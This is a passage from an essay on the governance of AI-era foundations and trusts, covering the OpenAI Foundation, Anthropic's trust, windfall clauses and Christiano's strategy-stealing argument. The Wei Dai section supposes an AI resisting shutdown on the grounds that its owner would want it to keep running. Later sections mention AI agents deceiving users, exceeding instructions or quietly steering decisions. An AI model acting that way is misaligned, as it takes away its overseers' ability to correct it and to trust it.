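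Staffing may be the easiest problem to fix. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and by September it still had no chief executive. It had hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

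OpenAI must lend the foundation any staff the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. This helps with expertise but not independence, since borrowed employees would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they will return to. A few permanent investigators would cost the foundation almost nothing relative to its wealth.

When the attorneys general announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony has since provided some evidence. It would be easier to judge how much if OpenAI explained those delays in its first annual report on the mission. The company had not published the report by early September 2026, but it was not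 due until about the end of October.

### How fast to give the money away

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, with no deadline, for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning work to prepare society for AI's dangers. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including in programmes on jobs and communities. That December, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026) reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

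The foundation is therefore keeping to its plan, and its grants have grown quickly from $41 million in 2025. But $1 billion is about 0.5% of a $200 billion fund. Norway plans to withdraw 2.7% of its oil fund next year, and American universities typically spend around 5% of their endowments. OpenAI's foundation would have to spend about $10 billion a year if the law treated it as a private foundation. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years to fulfil. Not For Private Gain finds this pace odd, given that Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

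A new foundation cannot spend $10 billion well with a handful of staff, and shares in a company that is not yet on the stock market may be hard to sell. Waiting has also paid off so far, since the stake gained about $60 billion in less than a year. But the case for waiting is weak for money meant to reduce AI's dangers. If AI goes badly wrong, OpenAI's shares may become worthless just as the chance to prevent the harm disappears.

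The foundation also has nearly all its wealth in one company, an even riskier position than Milton Hershey's trust was in. Hershey's trustees could not sell without giving up control of the company, but the OpenAI Foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N shares, so it could apparently sell many of its other shares and keep control. OpenAI plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, which would make selling much easier.

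Critics also worry about what the foundation pays for. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a charity that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have joined using company money. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the foundation's grant saved the company money, much as a restricted gift to a university can free tuition income for other uses. This objection seems weaker for the grants described in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The foundation gave $50 million to 163 local nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, without requiring them to use OpenAI's products.

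Hardly any grant could clearly break the foundation's terms, because "all of humanity" is as broad as the Rockefeller Foundation's "well-being of mankind". It is easier to judge whether the foundation is keeping to its purpose from its safety decisions, for which the 2025 agreements set specific duties.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. He left its board in 2018, later started a rival AI company, and sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that Sam Altman and others had breached it by turning the nonprofit's work into a business for private gain.

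OpenAI denied this. In a letter to California's attorney general about a petition that made some of the same arguments, OpenAI (2025) said that many of them "collapse under a fair account of the facts". After the attorneys general approved the restructuring, Musk's lawyer told Bloomberg Law that a "hastily arranged deal" could not make OpenAI's conduct lawful (*Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025).

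The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether his gifts had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

Time limits suit most lawsuits because memories fade and people need to rely on old decisions, but they work less well when a charity changes gradually. A donor may have no case at the first sign of commercial activity, yet may run out of time while waiting for clear proof. The trial still helped with enforcement, because Kolter revealed the two formal delays, and Taylor described the nonprofit as a grant-maker, only when lawyers questioned them under oath.

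### Anthropic's trust has votes but no money

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trust holds special shares that let it elect some of the company's directors, but it has no endowment. Its trustees choose their own successors and may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The trust's power grew in stages, and since April 2026 its appointees have made up a majority of the board.

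| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Money to spend | Shares worth nearly $200 billion | None |
| Power over the company's board | Appoints every director | Elects a majority |
| Direct power over releases | Can halt them | None |
| Who could end its control | Its own board | A large supermajority of stockholders |
| Who can enforce its terms | Attorneys general | The company and some large stockholders |

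Anthropic's trustees can support a costly delay without reducing any fund of their own. But they can't pay for medical research or independent safety tests, and they can influence a particular model only through the directors they elect.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue. Anthropic therefore gave itself and groups of long-standing stockholders the right to sue. This is an odd choice, since they may profit when the trustees neglect the public.

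The trustees and the company can amend most of the terms together. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, objected that Anthropic had not published enough detail to show how easily stockholders could do this. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes, which is a reasonable motive for the supermajority clause. But the clause leaves the final decision with the investors whose interests the trust is meant to balance.

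Anthropic is preparing to go public. A company that lists in the United States has to publish its charter, so outsiders should be able to check the trust's powers more easily. A listing also tends to spread shares among more owners, which would make a supermajority harder to assemble. But new shareholders who never chose the arrangement may press the board to weaken it, particularly after a delay that costs them money.

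### Common funds for AI profits

Both arrangements depend on one company's choices. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise would cost companies little when they made it, since hardly any expect such profits, but it would bind any company that earned them.

In one illustrative schedule, a company would give nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. Suppose world output is $110 trillion and a company earns $2.2 trillion in a year, or 2% of it. The company would owe about $10 billion on the second band and $220 billion on the third, roughly $230 billion in total.

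O'Keefe and colleagues did not settle who would distribute the money. They wanted the process to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies, but these aims may conflict. A company might prefer a foundation whose board it knows, while people in poorer countries might trust a body in which their governments had votes. Leaving the question open makes it easier to get a company to promise the money, but somebody would then have to decide after the sum had become enormous and people knew who stood to gain.

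More recent plans put governments in charge. In October 2025 Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI among several policy ideas worth studying. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to fund it, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens, much like Alaska's dividend. Citizens would then decide how to spend the payments, but politicians would still control their size.

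OpenAI also reportedly suggested in July 2026 that AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake. A government that owned such shares would face the same conflict as the OpenAI Foundation, because strict safety rules could reduce the value of its investment.

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would come from new shares or existing ones, possibly the foundation's. At the March valuation, 5% was worth about $43 billion, more than a fifth of the foundation's stake. If the foundation supplied it all, OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing. A gift to the US Treasury also would not clearly benefit all of humanity.

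## Letting AI systems gather resources before people decide their use

The OpenAI Foundation has a broad mission, but Paul Christiano has described gathering resources without choosing any purpose in advance. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, published in 2019, seven years before he joined the foundation's board, he argued that AI systems could gather wealth and power for people who do not yet know what they want in the long run, and that people could decide later how to use them.

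### The argument

Christiano imagines a world in which people control 99% of all resources and "unaligned" AI, meaning AI with goals that people do not share, controls the other 1%. People might still get less than 99% of the long-term future, because the AI seems to have the advantage of a goal that is already settled. If that goal is to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, the AI can start planning for it at once, while people are still arguing about what a good future would be.

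Christiano argues that most long-term goals first require much the same things, such as money, computers and security. An AI working for people can gather these the same way as an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, but put the money in its owners' account. He calls the result "flexible influence", because people can decide later what to do with it.

The 99% comes from an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred players ends up with 1% of the influence, so people have 99% in total. This requires the assumption in Christiano's title that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence.

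The name comes from game theory. In his replies to comments, Christiano explains that the AI working for people would find its plans by whatever procedure the unaligned AI uses to find its own. It therefore wouldn't need to steal or even see the unaligned AI's plans.

He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true and lists eleven ways it could fail, but he still considers it a good enough approximation to reason from. He also points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of having to outcompete it.

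### The years between gathering and deciding

The symmetry argument applies only to gathering resources. The paperclip-maker can spend its resources as soon as that suits its plan, but people need something to hold theirs until they decide how to use them. In trust terms, people are both settlors and beneficiaries, and the AI is roughly a trustee instructed to do little more than grow the assets, keep them safe and ask later what to do with them.

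Christiano worries most that people may learn to build capable AI without learning to make it serve their aims. The AI would then be like a trustee who keeps the fund. Several other failures he describes could ruin the plan even if the trustee were honest.

Later generations may want different things. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make them last. If he instead trusted his descendants to be wiser, he only had to wait and make sure that civilisation did nothing rash. Christiano leans towards trusting later generations, because his own values come from many generations that each gave way to the next. He would worry more if genetic engineering or some other technology changed what people want in stranger ways.

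In 2019 he also thought there was a good chance that machines would be making most decisions within 60 years, so one generation would no longer have to hand over to the next. He counts this as a small reason to worry less about drift, but it gives people born later more cause for concern. Those who controlled the machines could hold on to power indefinitely, with more control over later generations than any founder of a trust has ever had.

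Institutions may also develop their own agendas. It may be easier to build an effective organisation around something measurable, such as revenue, than around what people care about. Christiano thinks this is a real but smaller problem, because companies pass most of their influence on to staff and shareholders, and bureaucracies are bad at defending themselves.

The history of endowments partly supports him. At the Bishop Estate and 1MDB, individuals used an institution for their own ends, but the universities that hoarded their endowments after market losses are closer to what he fears. If developers trained an AI custodian to make a fund grow, it might learn the same reluctance to pay anything out.

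Persuasion is a more serious problem when an AI's purpose is left open than when it is fixed. If an AI is supposed to do "whatever Paul wants", a rival can change what it does by persuading Paul. Paul could protect himself by avoiding other people, but few would accept such a life. Some ideas may also be easier to spread than others, so people with simple values could persuade others in ways that people with subtler values could not.

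Suppose Edith Marlow leaves her £100,000 with an AI that must ask the town in 2060 how to spend it. A developer who wants a casino has decades to persuade the town. The AI could also steer the decision without saying anything false, by choosing which options to research. If Marlow had fixed the purpose herself, neither the developer nor the AI could have influenced that choice after her death.

### Sharing control among many holders

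Christiano's 99 groups also have to work together. Several unaligned AIs with precise goals might agree on a compromise and pursue it as one. People who don't yet know what they want cannot write down such a compromise, so they need some way of governing what they produce jointly.

The groups could pool their resources and hold a lottery. Each would have a 1 in 99 chance of controlling 99% of the world's resources, so its expected share would still be 1%. They could also save the resources for a later draw and use the time to become wiser and bargain over what the winner will do. Without a lottery, they could divide the proceeds fairly and then negotiate how to use them, vote to overrule certain uses, or delegate some decisions to parties they all trust. Christiano admits that many of these methods work much better among people who expect to want similar things or who trust one another.

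The delayed lottery is clever, because people tend to agree to fairer terms when they might lose. But it suits only people who are willing to risk ending up with nothing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research organisation, shows how much a gamble can cost. Two great powers each have an even chance of getting 10,000 units of resources or being left with 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a certain 100 units:

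√(10,000 × 1) = 100

An equal split would give each power 5,000. But they have to agree to it while either could still lose, because the winner will have no reason to share.

Forethought therefore favours allowing some binding deals early, although many people think such large commitments should wait until humanity has had time to reflect. A custodian could partly respect both views, because a deal can settle who owns which share and leave its use open. Forethought suggests limiting early deals in this way, capping what a person may stake (for example, at 10% of their future claim), and letting a later AI model void a badly conceived deal. Another option is to renegotiate in stages, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years.

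Even a fair division of wealth can lead to great inequality if people can sell their shares before they understand what the shares are worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. A trust that held the shares and barred their sale would have prevented this, but people who needed money for food would have had to wait.

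### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, was the most persistent critic in the discussion below Christiano's post. He thought Christiano was assuming that coordination is easy in the long run, and noted that the economist Robin Hanson considers governance hard. Public funds provide evidence for both views. Norway's parties have mostly kept to one spending limit for 25 years, while Alberta stopped making regular deposits after eleven years.

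Christiano wants AI to be "corrigible", which roughly means that it keeps people informed and lets them correct it or switch it off. Dai's main objection is that people make mistakes, and an AI that defers to them will lose to one that doesn't have to. He says that if he played chess against a superhuman opponent, he might see that it was taking better positions, but he could do nothing about it except let his own AI choose every move. Similarly, an AI's owner may not realise that a technology that takes a long time to develop will turn out to be vital.

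Christiano replied that the AI should follow what its owner would want on reflection, not only what the owner says now. An owner who understood Dai's argument would want the AI to use everything it knew about which resources are valuable.

This makes the AI more competitive but much harder to control. Dai pointed out that such an AI might conclude that its owner would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and so resist the owner's attempts to shut it down. Christiano accepted that people may want to make AI always obey such corrections, even when, on reflection, they would not want it to.

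That is the right rule for a custodian. An AI that overruled its owner would be guessing the wishes of a living person it could ask, in a dispute about its own power. A judge in a cy-près case also has to guess what someone would have wanted, but the founder is usually dead and the judge does not hold the money. However, the rule brings back some of the competitive disadvantage that Dai described.

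He also worried that a rival might use up things people would have valued to get things that only it finds useful. If people's AI copied this strategy, they might discover what they wanted too late. Dai thought this did not apply to Christiano's plan, in which people would work out their values, perhaps within a thousand years, before using most of the universe's resources. The concern still matters on a smaller scale. A custodian that clears a forest for data centres gains flexible influence, but some of the people it works for may have wanted the forest.

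Another objection was that some decisions cannot wait. Dai suggested that delay may be better measured by how much computing people have done than by how many years have passed, because bargaining can favour whoever commits first. Lukas Finnveden replied that only computing used to think about the bargain should count. An AI could then spend years designing better cooling systems without weakening its owners' position.

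### An AI in the trustee's place

Under current law, an AI cannot be a trustee. Brown, in *AI and trusteeship* (2025), explains that English trustees may delegate some tasks, but only to legal persons, which an AI program is not. Brown would let AI keep records and analyse investments while human trustees make the decisions and take responsibility for them. He disagrees with scholars such as Anselmo Reyes, who thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee with human "protectors" to assist it.

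Some of Brown's doubts about AI's judgement look dated. He cites a 1987 case in which one heir asked for his 46/80 of the shares in a company that owned a Torquay hotel. The court refused because a controlling stake is worth more than a proportional share of the company's value, so the other heirs would have lost out. Brown considers such reasoning beyond AI, but current models can follow it easily. His stronger objection is that nobody can hold a program liable for a loss.

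Trust law also depends on a court that the trustee cannot overrule and on someone with the right to bring a case there. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the old rule requiring a trust to have beneficiaries was meant to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. If an AI holds resources until humanity decides how to use them, nobody clearly has such a claim.

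A regulator could fill part of the gap. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) proposes modelling an "AI trust" on a type of British investment fund that is not a legal person but that the regulator can freeze, force to pay compensation or wind up. The regulator could also cut off an AI trust's computing power. These powers might work well for Marlow's £100,000, but they would be much less reliable if the AI ran the computers the regulator depended on. Even the Bishop Estate's trustees left only after pressure from federal officials outside Hawaii. If a custodian held a large part of the world's wealth, there might be no stronger authority to step in.

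A court can remove a human trustee who is unfit, neglects the trust or cannot be found. If an AI trustee does not resist, replacing it could be as simple as loading a different model, but the new model may have the same faults. Ten copies of one model would also share its faults, so dividing a fund among them would do little to reduce the yearly risk of losing everything.

The developer that trains and updates the AI has more lasting power over the fund than any one version of the AI. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, therefore places fiduciary duties on the developer. Loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests before the user's, and care requires it to look for harm that users cannot detect. Good faith limits its reasons for revising the system, and candour requires it to tell users about important changes.

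Lange writes about assistants that people rely on for weeks or months, but the argument seems even stronger for an AI that holds people's property. If the company behind Marlow's custodian also sells computing power, it has a conflict of interest whenever the custodian buys from it. On Lange's account, this breaches the duty of loyalty even if the town loses nothing, as it would for a human trustee. The company must remove the conflict if it can, and otherwise keep the conflict from influencing decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

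Outsiders may struggle to detect such a conflict. Companies routinely add their own instructions to users' requests to an AI, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that secret instructions could make the agent act against the person it is supposed to serve.

Developers can also go bankrupt. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses giving an AI a guardian, a person or body that the law can punish, but notes that the AI becomes an "orphan" if the guardian disappears. When Barings collapsed, Barclays replaced it as trustee of the National Fund and the money was safe. An AI custodian would likewise need someone to replace its developer, because an orphaned AI with a large fund could be dangerous. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that the line between managing someone else's property and owning it can "dissolve quickly in practice".

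Keeping accounts is probably where an AI could most easily do better than people. Trustees must keep accounts and show them to beneficiaries, and an AI could record every transaction and the information it had at the time. Its reasons are harder to check, because a model's explanation of a decision may not describe what produced it. English law does not generally require human trustees to explain their discretionary decisions, but it would be sensible to demand more explanation from an AI, because judges know much less about how an AI might go wrong than about how people do, such as by favouring friends. AI agents still sometimes deceive their users or exceed their instructions, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warned and as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

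An AI might also preserve a founder's intentions better than a will does. In the podcast episode *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025), an American estates lawyer describes training a model on a founder's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. Trustees could then ask it what she would have wanted. To get around the rule that software cannot be a trustee, a company could serve as trustee, and its rules could require its human manager to follow the model's directions.

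Murphy suggests such a model could have helped in the dispute over Beryl Buck's gift to Marin County. It might have helped, but Buck apparently never foresaw how much her stock would be worth, so the model's answer would have been a guess, as the judge's was. The model would also have kept reflecting the opinions she held when she died, whereas Buck might have changed her mind had she lived. Murphy acknowledges the danger of dead-hand control.

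An AI that gathers flexible influence needs a much simpler record of the founders' wishes, because their main instruction is to let other people decide. But the founders still have to specify whom the AI should ask, when, and what happens if those people disagree. Christiano's essay leaves most of this open, whereas Benjamin Franklin's will set a date and named the governments that would decide how to spend the final payout.

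### The cost of going slowly

Cy-près cases are slow, which gives people time to object to a change of purpose. An AI could move an entire fund before anyone noticed. Its designers could make it wait, for example by requiring a month's notice before any transfer of more than 1% of the fund, but a rival AI might not have the same restriction.

How much people lose by waiting depends on how much more slowly their resources grow and how long they take to decide. Suppose the unaligned AI's 1% grows by 10% a year and people's 99% grows by only 9%, because their AI has to stop and ask. After fifty years people would still have 98.4% of the total, and the unaligned AI would need about 500 years to catch up. If the rates were 20% and 10%, it would catch up in 53 years. People therefore lose little if the difference in growth rates is small and they decide within a few decades.

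People also want to enjoy some of their resources now. If they invested only a tenth of their resources in influencing the future and the AI invested everything, the AI's share of that influence would rise from 1% to about 9%. Christiano thinks the majority might recover some of that influence by taxing savers.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a harder case in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. He imagines "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. The paperclip-maker would agree to stop such waste because it needs material for paperclips, but locusts have no reason to agree. People saving resources for later are at a particular disadvantage against them. Carlsmith adds that agents that reflect less, or use no resources to keep their values stable, may also have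 an advantage.

Nobody knows whether locusts would win. One commenter on the talk estimated about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and so that ignoring the problem would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. He also finds this frightening, because a body strong enough to enforce such limits could become a tyranny or stop people from learning and changing. That body would be a custodian with more power than the AI systems it policed, and people would need some way to remove it too.
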